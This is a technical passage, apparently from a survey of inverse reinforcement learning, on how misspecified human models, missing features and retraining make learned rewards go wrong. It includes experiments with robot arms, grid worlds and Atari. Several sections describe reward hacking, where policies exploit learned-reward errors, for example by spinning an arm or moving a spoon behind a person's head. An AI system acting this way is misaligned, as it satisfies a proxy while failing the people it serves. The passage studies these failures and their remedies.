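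A guarantee that the learned reward is within 0.5 of the true one is useless, because a learner could meet it by ignoring the demonstrations and returning a reward that is the same everywhere. Such a reward is exactly 0.5 away from every reward under which some policies are better than others. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at this distance as nearly orthogonal, or almost unrelated, which is a little too strong. By their formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart.

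A smaller error in the discount factor can still reverse the ranking, but only with more extreme rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, the detour becomes the better route once x exceeds 1.25. At 0.989, x must exceed 11, and at 0.9899 it must exceed 101.

### Slightly wrong dynamics

An error in the transition function has the same effect through redistribution, because a learner with the wrong probabilities also miscalculates the average reward of an action.

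On the slippery grid described earlier, a reward of −1 for landing directly right and +2 for landing diagonally right makes the robot go right, because going right earns +1 on average. A learner that models the floor as dry predicts that every move goes straight, so under its model the same reward favours going left.

A smaller error is enough if the rewards are larger. Each row below describes a reward that averages +1 on the real floor but −1 on the floor that the learner assumes:

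| Assumed chance of a diagonal landing (really 66.7%) | Reward for landing directly right | Reward for landing diagonally right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | +2 |
| 60% | −19 | +11 |
| 66% | −199 | +101 |

If leftward moves have the opposite rewards, a demonstrator with any of these rewards moves around the real floor exactly like one who earns +1 each time it lands further right. A learner with a wrong model of the floor can therefore confuse two rewards that are opposites under that model.

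Skalse and Abate prove that no distance below 0.5 is safe here either, even if the learner is wrong about only one action in one state. A new behavioural model is unlikely to help, because any policy that depends on the reward only through the optimal values Q⋆ has the same weakness. Redistribution leaves Q⋆ unchanged. An error about where episodes start does no harm, since two rewards with the same optimal policies still share them when the starting states change.

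### An adversarial case and a linear bound

Hong and colleagues begin with a negative result of their own. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the demonstrator's choices, of

log(π(a | s) / π̂(a | s))

where π is the demonstrator's policy and π̂ the policy that the learner's model predicts for the same reward. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between its inferred and true parameters.

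*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* shows that a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model, in every state and for every reward, and the learner can still get their reward badly wrong. Such a demonstrator can be constructed for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. The squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two parameter settings. This happens even when the recorded actions are the ones the demonstrator is most likely to take.

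In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward has a single parameter θ. Low numbers are better when θ is near 0, and high numbers are better when it is near 1. The person is Boltzmann-rational with one exception: if θ is below 0.001, a tiny interval around one number becomes a billion times more attractive. Suppose that number is 1 and the only demonstration is a choice of 1. The learner doesn't account for the exception, so it infers that θ is close to 1 when it is actually close to 0.

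Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, and the arithmetic supports this. The interval has to be extremely narrow to keep the person's behaviour close to the model. If it is 10⁻¹² wide, the person picks a number inside it less than once in a thousand choices, even though no number outside it has a higher probability density. The bias also has to target exactly the actions that the learner later records.

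Their positive result requires the policies to be strongly log-concave. This means that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some c > 0. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Under this assumption,

E[‖θ̂ − θ‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π ‖ π̂)]

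where the first average is over possible sets of demonstrations and the second is over the states that the demonstrator visits. If the model error falls to a quarter, the bound on the squared reward error does too, which halves the bound on the typical error in the parameters.

The constant c can be small when the demonstrator is very reliable, which weakens the guarantee. For a Boltzmann choice between two actions with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better action. If the gap in reward can be as large as 5, c is at most 0.0066, and the bound multiplies the model error by at least 300.

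Log-concavity can also fail in an ordinary environment. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3 × 3 grid, where the value of moving up from the centre is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is best only when θ is below 4 or above 6. Someone who moves up could therefore have a low θ or a high one, and a learner that picks the wrong range makes a large error.

For a wrong discount factor, they bound the model error by

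2 |A| R_max |γ̂ − γ| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest possible reward, and γ̂ and γ the assumed and real discount factors. A similar bound for wrong dynamics is proportional to the largest error in the transition probabilities. Both shrink to zero along with the learner's mistake, but they are very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 4, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a real one of 0.97, the bound is about 667. A model that simply picked among the five actions at random would have an error of at most log 5, or 1.6. The formula therefore offers no useful guarantee at realistic values, and the case for optimism depends mostly on the experiments.

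### Experiments with simulated and human demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested whether small model errors lead to small reward errors in two kinds of task:

| Task | What the learner had to infer | The demonstrator's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of 8 × 4 squares, three layouts | The reward for reaching the goal | Underestimating how often moves go astray, or discounting too steeply |
| Lunar Lander, three positions of the landing pad | The horizontal position of the pad | Misjudging how strongly the thrusters push, or not having finished learning |
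| Lunar Lander with simplified controls | The horizontal position of the pad | The real faults of ten people |

On the grids, the agent could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. There was lava along the way, and each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. A demonstrator who underestimated this chance headed for the goal even when the waypoint was the sensible choice, while one who discounted too steeply settled for the waypoint. The learner assumed the demonstrator had neither fault and chose among 64 possible values for the goal, from 1 to 4. It used the exact frequencies of the demonstrator's actions, so there was no sampling noise.

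In all three layouts, small model errors came with small reward errors, and the reward error grew less than proportionally. A given false belief about the moves distorted the reward more in one layout than in the others, but it also changed the demonstrator's behaviour more there. The KL divergence therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did. The simulated Lunar Lander experiments, each with ten independent sets of 10,000 observations, showed the same pattern.

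The ten human players generally failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was off centre. Hong and colleagues pooled the players' recordings and used behavioural cloning to train a single policy, which served as the demonstrator. The learner's model of the demonstrator started as a near-optimal player, and the researchers mixed in a growing share of the human policy. As this share grew, the reward error fell, with no sign that a small remaining error in the model could greatly distort the reward. They found the same when they kept the model fixed and varied the demonstrator.

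This is encouraging, but the test was easy. Mixing the true policy into the model moves it directly towards the truth, whereas a researcher who adds a plausible bias might make the model worse in some situations. Pooling the players also averages out their differences. In every experiment, the learner had to infer only one number, and the rest of the reward was given.

### Why the two sets of results differ

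Skalse and Abate's proofs about the discount factor and dynamics depend on an ambiguity that disappears when the learner already knows all but one number in the reward. The proofs take two rewards that produce the same behaviour under one discount factor or transition function and show that they produce different behaviour under another. If a learner only has to locate a landing pad, its candidate rewards don't include one that adds 9.9 to one step and subtracts 10 from the next, a change that cancels out at a discount factor of 0.99.

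Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases. Normalising the reward, as economists do, would make it unique, but it adds another assumption that can also be wrong.

The two groups also treat extreme rewards differently. Hong and colleagues' bounds for wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics contain R_max, the largest reward the learner considers possible. Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size, so a large enough reward can magnify any mistake the learner makes, however small.

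If no step in the three-state example can be worth more than 5 or less than −5, x can be at most about 5.05. With a discount factor of 0.989, the altered detour then has a return of at most 0.994, so going straight remains the better route. With a discount factor of 0.95, the detour's return can reach 1.15, which still reverses the order. When rewards are limited, a small error in the discount factor does less damage than a large one, as Hong and colleagues would expect. The limit helps only when it is not enormous compared with the differences that decide the demonstrator's choices.

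As a measure of reward error, the squared distance between parameters has the same flaws as the Euclidean distance between rewards, but they matter little for the position of a landing pad, which has a fixed and meaningful scale. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that people infer rewards to use them in new environments, some of which can magnify a small disagreement between rewards, so the parameter error doesn't bound how badly a robot will perform there. The STARC distance does bound the loss in performance, but only in one environment at a time.

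Skalse and Abate's definition is also much stricter, because a single pair of rewards is enough to violate it, even if the learner would do well with almost every other reward. The earlier theorems show that some rewards will mislead the learner, but they do not estimate how common those rewards are. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore overstate the theorems when they summarise them as showing that a wrong behavioural model almost always produces an incorrect reward.

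Statisticians have found the same contrast in Bayesian inference. Hong and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Owhadi and colleagues that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, and a 2020 result by Sprungk that the inference is stable if one measures the similarity of models differently.

### Whether restricting the rewards rescues the inference

Skalse and Abate show that excluding extreme and contrived rewards can avoid their negative results. In their example, the learner knows that only one transition in the environment earns any reward. No two such rewards differ by potential shaping, so the argument about discount factors no longer applies. A robot that earns +10 for setting the cup down on one spot, and nothing for spills or delays, might fit this description.

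Many algorithms use a more familiar restriction, letting the reward depend on the state and action but not on the next state. This may not help, even though it seems to leave no room for redistribution. Shaping such a reward still adds the discounted average potential of the next state, so the learner is still exposed to errors in both the discount factor and the transition function.

A preference for simple rewards would be a softer restriction. Suppose the true reward has a 95% probability of belonging to some set of likely rewards, and the learner always picks a reward from that set if one fits. If the model is ε-robust within the set, then the learned reward is within ε of the truth with at least 95% probability. Skalse and Abate make this argument but do not identify a realistic set for which the standard models are robust, so this protection is only a possibility.

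Villin and colleagues give a more recent positive result for learning from several environments when the expert is slightly wrong about the goal. They assume that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model for a reward close to the true one, and that this reward is the same in every environment. More demonstrations don't remove the resulting error, but the error stays in proportion to the expert's own loss.

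They also work out the effect of assuming the wrong temperature. It contributes an error that grows with the square of the mismatch, so being wrong by 20% can do four times as much damage as being wrong by 10%. (A constant error in β doesn't change how a reward ranks policies, but it matters here because their measure of performance also counts how random the policy is.)

Such an expert meets almost exactly the condition that Skalse and Abate found for a tolerable error, so the two results agree. The analysis doesn't extend to someone like Alice, whose choice between the cafe and the doughnut shop depends on how close each one is. No single reward near her true one fits all her choices. The analysis also assumes that the learner knows the dynamics of each environment, so it doesn't solve the problem of the slippery grid.

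Skalse and Abate call for algorithms designed to withstand misspecification. As an example, they cite a 2021 paper by Viano and colleagues, *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, which studies the effect of the learner having the wrong transition function and proposes an algorithm to reduce it. The theorems apply to any algorithm that simply returns any reward that fits the behaviour under its assumed dynamics. To avoid them, an algorithm must either have some further basis for choosing among those rewards or give up an exact fit.

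Each of these remedies rules out some rewards in advance, so it helps only if the true reward is not one of them. For example, a reward limit of 5 per step protects the three-state learner from a small discount error, but it would also prevent it from representing a task in which one mistake is a hundred times worse than a wasted step.

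## When the learner's features cannot express the true reward

The most common way to rule out rewards in advance is to fix the form of the reward function. Many methods use a weighted sum of features an engineer has chosen, so the learned reward can depend only on those features. Others use a neural network that takes joint angles or camera images directly as input. A large enough network can represent almost any reward, but a handful of demonstrations may not identify the right one.

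### A detour credited to the wrong feature

Suppose a user guides a robot arm to show it how to carry a cup past a laptop. The user takes a detour to avoid spilling on the laptop, and the detour happens to lead away from a colleague at the table. The learner's only features are path length and distance from the colleague.

| | Straight over the laptop | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | 1 m | 1.4 m |
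| Distance from the colleague at the halfway point | 0.4 m | 0.9 m |
| True reward (−10 per metre travelled, −6 for crossing the laptop) | −16 | −14 |
| Learned reward (−10 per metre travelled, +12 per metre from the colleague) | −5.2 | −3.2 |
| Learned reward after the colleague changes sides | −5.2 | −12.8 |

If the user is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they take the detour 88% of the time, which implies that the detour is worth 2 more than the straight path. Suppose the learner already knows the penalty for length. The detour's extra 0.4 m lowers its reward by 4, so the learner's only other feature, distance from the colleague, must add 6. That distance is 0.5 m greater on the detour, so the learner infers a reward of 12 per metre.

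This reward predicts the user's choices perfectly. But if the colleague moves to the other side of the table, the detour passes within 0.1 m of them, and a robot trained on the learned reward carries the cup over the laptop.

### Checking whether any reward fits

A Bayesian learner has to divide all its probability among the rewards it can represent, even if every one of them is wrong. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, proposed a way for a robot to notice this. Their method infers β together with the reward and treats it as a measure of how well the robot's features explain the person's behaviour. They otherwise use the maximum entropy model, so the probability P(x | θ, β) of a demonstrated trajectory x is proportional to exp(−β θ · Φ(x)), where Φ(x) contains the trajectory's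 feature totals and θ their weights, which here represent penalties. The method works as follows:

1. List the candidates. The experiments used 19 weightings of three features (efficiency of motion, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop) and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Every weighting has length 1, because otherwise a larger θ could stand in for a larger β.
2. Give every pair of θ and β the same probability.
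3. After each demonstration, multiply each pair's probability by P(x | θ, β) and rescale. Calculating P(x | θ, β) exactly would mean comparing x with every possible trajectory, so the researchers used 1,500 samples instead.
4. Check which values of β are now the most probable.

If some weighting makes the demonstration nearly optimal, the probability concentrates on that weighting and a high β. If none does, a high β would make the demonstration extremely unlikely, so the probability shifts to low values of β. At β = 0.01, a trajectory with 1 more unit of penalty is only 1% less likely, so the demonstration hardly changes the robot's belief about the weights. The robot can then ask for clarification or keep its earlier plan.

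Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who guided a robot arm with seven joints as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop:

| What the participants tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weighting with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in every weighting |
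| The same, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weighting from all 12 |

In the third row, the robot made the same kind of mistake as in the example above, with the laptop and person reversed. Some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot's laptop feature explained them well. Confidence fell when the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, because other participants had gone close to the laptop. The check therefore catches a missing feature only if the demonstrations separate it from the robot's existing features.

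The last row shows that confidence can also be low when no feature is missing. The robot's formula added up the distance from the table along the whole path, so the best trajectory went straight down to the table and stayed there. Most people instead lowered the cup gradually.

### Learning less from unexplained corrections

People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves. The inference has to be fast in this case, so Bobu and colleagues used a shortcut. They compare the person's push u with u⋆, the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

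β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u⋆‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight the person is assumed to put on effort. Suppose the robot has a feature for height above the table but none for the angle of the cup. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, which is close to the smallest push that would lower it that far, so β̂ is high. Someone who twists the wrist to level the cup may also lower it slightly, but a much smaller push would have lowered it by that amount, so β̂ is low.

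The robot converts β̂ into a probability p that its features explain the push, using recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It then updates its weights by

θ_new = θ − αp(Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R))

where x_R is the path it had planned, x_D is the path that the push implies and α is the learning rate. At p = 1 this is the standard update, and at p = 0 the robot learns nothing from the push.

Another 12 people corrected either the height or the angle of a cup. In the half of the tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, the method ended significantly closer to the desired feature values than a standard learner with a fixed β. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes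 sense because a robot that ignores a correction avoids learning something false but still doesn't learn to level the cup.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that when a low β̂ indicates a poor fit, their method can't tell whether the cause is a missing feature or a wrong behavioural model. A biased operator may therefore look like one with an unknown goal. They also expect the check to work less well with more flexible rewards, because some reward will then fit almost any single demonstration.

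### Teaching the missing feature

Once the robot detects that a feature is missing, a person can teach it that feature directly. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) introduced "feature traces" for this purpose. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person places the robot's arm above the laptop and moves the arm steadily away. A neural network then learns to give earlier states in the trace higher values than later ones, using the formula T-REX uses to compare trajectories.

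Every pair of states in a trace is a training example, so a trace of 31 states, about the average length, provides 465 comparisons. A second term in the training objective favors the same high value at the start of every trace and the same low value at the end. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then learns the weight from the correction it couldn't explain before.

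On a real robot arm, an expert could teach simple features, such as height above the table, with about four traces. From 10 traces, the network learned only the general shape of a harder feature, which penalised passing over or between two objects.

Bobu and colleagues compared rewards built this way with those from a neural-network version of maximum entropy IRL. When one of three features was missing, their rewards were closer to the true reward at every amount of data they tried, up to 10 traces or demonstrations. This held even when 12 novices taught the features in a simulator and the IRL method learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

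The advantage was less reliable when the robot started with no features. With features taught by experts, the method did better on rewards that combined two or three features, but with features taught by novices it had no reliable advantage. The novices had to drag a three-dimensional arm with a mouse, which several found frustrating. But they knew which feature to teach, whereas a user at home would first have to work out what the robot was missing.

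### Networks that learn false features

If a reward network takes the raw state as input, nobody has to list the features, but the network can learn to reward something that merely correlates with success. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion".

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a clear example in a small grid world. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square placed at random in the top left or bottom right corner. They trained a network to predict this reward from images of the grid before and after each move. The true rule needs the first image to locate the goal, but the network's output depended almost entirely on the second. Because the agent covers the goal when it reaches it, the network had learned to output 1 when no goal was visible in the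 second image and 0 otherwise.

Tests on edited images confirmed this. The network's output was close to 1 when the goal was erased and close to 0 when there were two goals, even when the agent had just reached one of them. In a new environment with goals in both corners, the network output about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for everything else.

Yet a policy trained on these wrong rewards did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, probably because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one. Michaud and colleagues write that adding an object that makes every goal disappear when the agent touches it would be disastrous, but they did not test this.

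Their Atari results also show that a network can use the wrong information without ruining the policy. In the game Seaquest, the reward network relied mainly on the score display:

| Seaquest | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Score visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Score hidden | 934 | 540 |

Hiding the score made the learned reward much noisier, but the policy trained on it earned 58% as much as one trained on the true reward, up from 41% when the score was visible. Checking which pixels a network uses is therefore a good way to discover a false feature, but a poor way to predict how much harm that feature will do.

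These networks learned by regression on the true rewards and did not have to infer them from behaviour. Demonstrations contain much less information about the reward, so a network trained on them is at least as free to learn such shortcuts. Like demonstrations, however, the training data came from an expert policy and rarely showed anything going wrong.

### High accuracy and poor behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found more harmful errors when they trained reward networks on comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The comparisons were synthetic, with the true reward deciding which trajectory was better. With 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks, they obtained these results:

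| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success of policy trained on the learned reward | Success of policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the bad policies above the good ones, so weak policy training can't explain the failures. In the reaching task, high joint speeds were slightly more common in good trajectories, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the result.

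Removing irrelevant inputs didn't fix the feeding task, because the main error involved a relevant input. In most training trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. It gave even higher rewards for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

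A missing input could be just as harmful. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward network, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, even though it could not observe the food either. So an input the robot doesn't need when it acts may still be essential for learning the reward.

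Even including all the relevant inputs is not always enough. The scratching task requires contact at the right place, enough movement between contacts and limited force. The learned reward failed to combine these requirements even with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added a ready-made feature that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

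The comparisons included many poor trajectories, which expert demonstrations usually lack, so a network trained only on demonstrations would have even less evidence against a false feature. However, many IRL methods compare the demonstrations with the current policy's behaviour, so if that policy starts spinning, the next update can lower the reward for spinning. This correction stops once the reward is frozen, so Tien and colleagues' results are most relevant to retraining.

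### Too few features or too much freedom

A robot can learn from a few demonstrations if its reward function uses a short list of features, but that list may leave out something the expert cares about. A neural network can represent the missing preference, but it needs enough varied data to rule out other rewards that fit the demonstrations. As a compromise, recent methods use language models to supply some of the structure.

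Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, pair each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for that instruction. Training then penalises the reward network for responding to the others:

L_mask = Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |R(s with number j altered) − R(s)|

where mⱼ is 1 if the language model considers number j relevant and 0 if not. In simulation, a similar network that received the instruction without this penalty needed 4.7 times as much data on average to do equally well.

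They also tested the trade-off directly by deleting the supposedly irrelevant numbers. With perfectly accurate marks, deletion also did better than using the instruction alone. With the language model's marks it did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, probably because it sometimes removed something relevant. Wrong marks did less harm with the penalty, since the network could still use a wrongly marked number if the demonstrations gave strong enough evidence that it mattered.

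On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, the method reduced regret by 44.8% compared with using the instruction alone. With perfect marks, the reduction was 59.4%. The test chose the best of a fixed set of trajectories, so it couldn't reveal errors that a newly trained policy might find outside that set.

An instruction can be as ambiguous as a demonstration. If the user in the cup example said only "Stay away", the learner couldn't determine whether they meant the laptop or the colleague. Hwang and colleagues had a language model compare the demonstration with the shortest path and suggest what the person might have meant. Its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. But when a detour avoids both the laptop and the colleague, the comparison alone can't show which one the person meant.

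*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) restricts the reward more tightly, to a short computer program. A language model writes candidate programs after seeing expert and random trajectories. The method keeps the programs that best separate expert states from the rest, and the language model revises them based on where they fail. On a set of grid-world tasks, policies trained on the resulting program succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the true reward and 31% for an adversarial method with a neural-network reward. GRACE needed eight expert trajectories per task, while the adversarial method had 2,000.

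That comparison overstates the benefit of using code, because the program read a grid that already listed the type and colour of every object, while the network had to work from images. The demonstrations also came from an algorithm that solved each task optimally. On a simulated humanoid with many joints, neural rewards learned from 200 trajectories scored higher than the programs, at about 6,500 against 5,800–5,900. Sapora and colleagues say that code is poorly suited to inputs such as pixels.

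Someone must still choose features when the reward is written as code. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, points out that such rewards require a symbolic description of the environment, which an expert supplies in one of its examples. If that description omits laptops, no program written from it can penalise carrying a cup over one.

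## What happens when a new policy is trained on the learned reward

An error in a learned reward does harm only once a policy acts on it, as happens in retraining. Retraining means freezing the learned reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy tries behaviour that the demonstrations never showed.

### Optimisation selects for overestimates

Suppose a robot can carry the cup in 1,000 equally poor ways, and the learned reward scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.5. The typical error is about 0.4 in size and is equally likely to raise or lower the score. But training picks the option with the highest score, and the highest of 1,000 such errors averages about 1.6, rising to about 2.4 with a million options.

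The errors can also hide a good option. If the robot has one more way of carrying the cup, with a true reward 1 higher than the others, that option gets the top score only about 12% of the time.

The result is reward hacking, where the policy scores high on the learned reward but does badly on the true one. This can happen even when training works properly, and a better optimiser can make it worse because it searches more of the options. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study by Pan and colleagues of flawed hand-written rewards. In that study, giving the agent a larger policy network sometimes raised its score on the flawed reward and lowered its true performance.

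The same thing can happen within a single training run. A reward learned from careful demonstrations may favour speed because the faster demonstrations were better. Training on that reward first improves a slow robot by making it faster, but then makes it faster than any demonstrator, and it spills the drink. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) found that performance rose and then fell in this way across a wide range of environments and reward functions. The paper proposes an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the fall, and proves bounds on the remaining regret.

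### Low average error, high regret

The usual check on a learned reward is its average error on data like its training data. A 2024 paper by Fluri and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, examines whether a low error of this kind guarantees low regret. The error is an average over a fixed distribution D of states and actions,

E_D[|R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)|] ≤ ε

and the regret is that of the worst policy that could be optimal under such an R̂. If D covers every state and action, a small enough ε does guarantee low regret. But for any fixed ε, however small, there are realistic distributions D under which a reward with that error leads to a bad policy.

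A short calculation shows why. Let d_π(s, a) be the share of its time, discounted, that policy π spends on each state and action, and let C_π be the largest value of d_π/D. The learned reward then misjudges π by at most C_π ε per step. If π̂ is optimal under the learned reward and π⋆ under the true one, the regret satisfies

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ (C_π⋆ + C_π̂) ε / (1 − γ)

When the data are demonstrations from an optimal expert, C_π⋆ is 1, its best possible value. C_π̂ is the problem, because nobody knows in advance where the new policy will go. Suppose the expert carries the cup over the laptop in one recorded step out of 1,000, and the learned reward overrates those steps by 10 but is right about all the others. Its average error over the recorded steps is only 0.01. For a policy that spends all its time above the laptop, C_π̂ is 1,000, and the learned reward overrates that policy by 10 at every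 step. If the expert never carries the cup over the laptop, C_π̂ for that policy is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

Choosing the data more cleverly doesn't solve this. If there are 1,000 bad policies that share no state-action pairs (a robot arm with seven joints has far more ways to fail than that), at least one of them accounts for at most 0.1% of the data, whatever D is. A reward that gives the maximum value to every step of that policy and is correct everywhere else has an average error of at most 0.1% of the reward's range, yet the bad policy is optimal under it.

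*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that an ordinary learner can end up with a harmful reward. This is a worst-case result, like the earlier theorems on misspecification. The paper constructs a problem with four options in which the learner fits the reward to comparisons by maximum likelihood and then takes the top-scoring option. Its average loss is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that such failures arise because an option with very few samples can, by chance, get a higher estimate than a good option with many.

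### What restores the guarantee

One remedy is pessimism, or lowering the estimated reward of options that the data rarely contain. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* shows that the data then have to cover only one good policy, rather than every policy the optimiser might consider. In the four-option problem, a pessimistic learner's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. In IRL, the expert demonstrations do cover a good policy, at least in the environment where the expert gave them. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) points out that the proof also requires the rewards to stay within fixed limits, which a neural network's outputs may not do.

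Another remedy is to keep the new policy close to a trusted one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from the correlation r between the learned and the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Measure both rewards in standard deviations, and let "gain" be the improvement in average reward per step over the reference policy. The guarantee then amounts to

true gain ≥ (learned gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

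where χ² measures how far the new policy's visits differ from the reference policy's. At r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, the new policy is certain to be an improvement once its learned gain exceeds 0.44. At r = 0.5 it needs 0.87. Training can therefore maximise the learned reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the weight of the penalty as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the learned reward.

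In the *Correlated Proxies* experiments, penalising differences in the states visited worked better than the more common penalty on differences in actions. A small change in actions can lead to very different states.

This guarantee is weaker than low regret, because it ensures only that the new policy beats the reference. Fluri and colleagues prove that a mismatch between error and regret can persist even with such penalties. The penalty also works against the purpose of retraining. If the table has moved, the robot has to go where the reference policy did not, and the correlation r gives no information about the reward there.

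### Why the last reward suits only the last policy

Older IRL methods, such as those of Abbeel and Ng or Ziebart and colleagues, find the best policy for every candidate reward before updating that reward, so each step includes a retraining test. If a reward has a loophole, the best policy uses it, and the next update removes it.

Adversarial methods alternate small updates to the reward and the policy, so the policy improves gradually and never restarts from scratch. By the end of training, the classifier that supplies the reward only has to distinguish the expert from a policy that is nearly as good, so it may no longer recognise a bad policy, such as one that has just been initialised.

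In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) trained a policy on the simulated half-cheetah with GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), the standard classifier-based method, and saved the classifier every five iterations. They then trained a separate policy on the true reward and used each saved classifier to score that policy's behaviour from every stage of its training. The early classifiers gave poor behaviour low rewards, but the final one gave it higher rewards than good behaviour.

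Their remedy, DARL, uses the average of all the saved classifiers as the reward. It also removes information about the next state from the classifier's input, so that the reward depends less on the original dynamics. To test the rewards, they trained new policies in environments with gravity between about half and twice the Earth's. They counted how often the learned and true rewards agreed on whether a training update had improved the policy:

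| Task | Expert's return | Return of the policy trained alongside GAIL's reward | Agreement with true reward, GAIL | Agreement with true reward, DARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,958 | 2,968 | 26% | 91% |
| Half-cheetah | 3,930 | 4,252 | 63% | 92% |
| Hopper | 3,316 | 3,229 | 70% | 93% |
| Walker | 3,272 | 3,361 | 60% | 94% |

New policies trained on GAIL's final reward failed to reach the expert's level even in the original environments, although the returns from those environments would suggest that GAIL had succeeded in all four tasks. The state-only reward of Fu and colleagues, which had partly transferred to a disabled ant, agreed with the true reward on only 29–61% of updates here.

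DARL's results depend heavily on how much information it removes, and Luo and colleagues used three different settings across the four tasks. When they changed joint friction as well as gravity, an ant trained on the DARL reward did much worse than one that kept its old policy.

Other remedies aim to stabilise the training itself. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies adversarial IRL to language models, keeps examples from earlier policies, updates the classifier several times per policy update and caps the rewards. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) limits each change to the reward so that the likelihood of the expert's behaviour provably rises, provided the policy is exactly optimal each time. This addresses instability, but a reward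 that makes the demonstrations highly likely can still misjudge behaviour unlike them.

### EvIL: retraining in the original environment

In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) made retraining the main test. They gave a GAIL-style learner 100 trajectories from a simulated expert, froze the final reward and trained a new policy on it in the same environment. The learner already included common stability improvements, and its reward depended only on the state.

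The new policies did far worse than the expert. In the ant task, the new policy's true return was negative. In the hopper, walker and humanoid tasks, the true return stopped improving below the expert's. Neither the robot nor its surroundings had changed, so a change in dynamics can't explain these failures.

Sapora and colleagues made three main changes to the inference, and called the result IRL++:

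- They trained the classifier on trajectories from all past policies, instead of only the latest. This gives it a steadier objective and keeps it from forgetting what bad behaviour looks like.
- They trained five policies and five classifiers, and used the classifiers' average as the reward.
- They occasionally reset a policy to random weights, often at first and less often later. Each reset forces the classifier to deal with a beginner again, as it will have to in retraining.

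They measured how closely the learned reward correlated with the true one on states that the learner visited:

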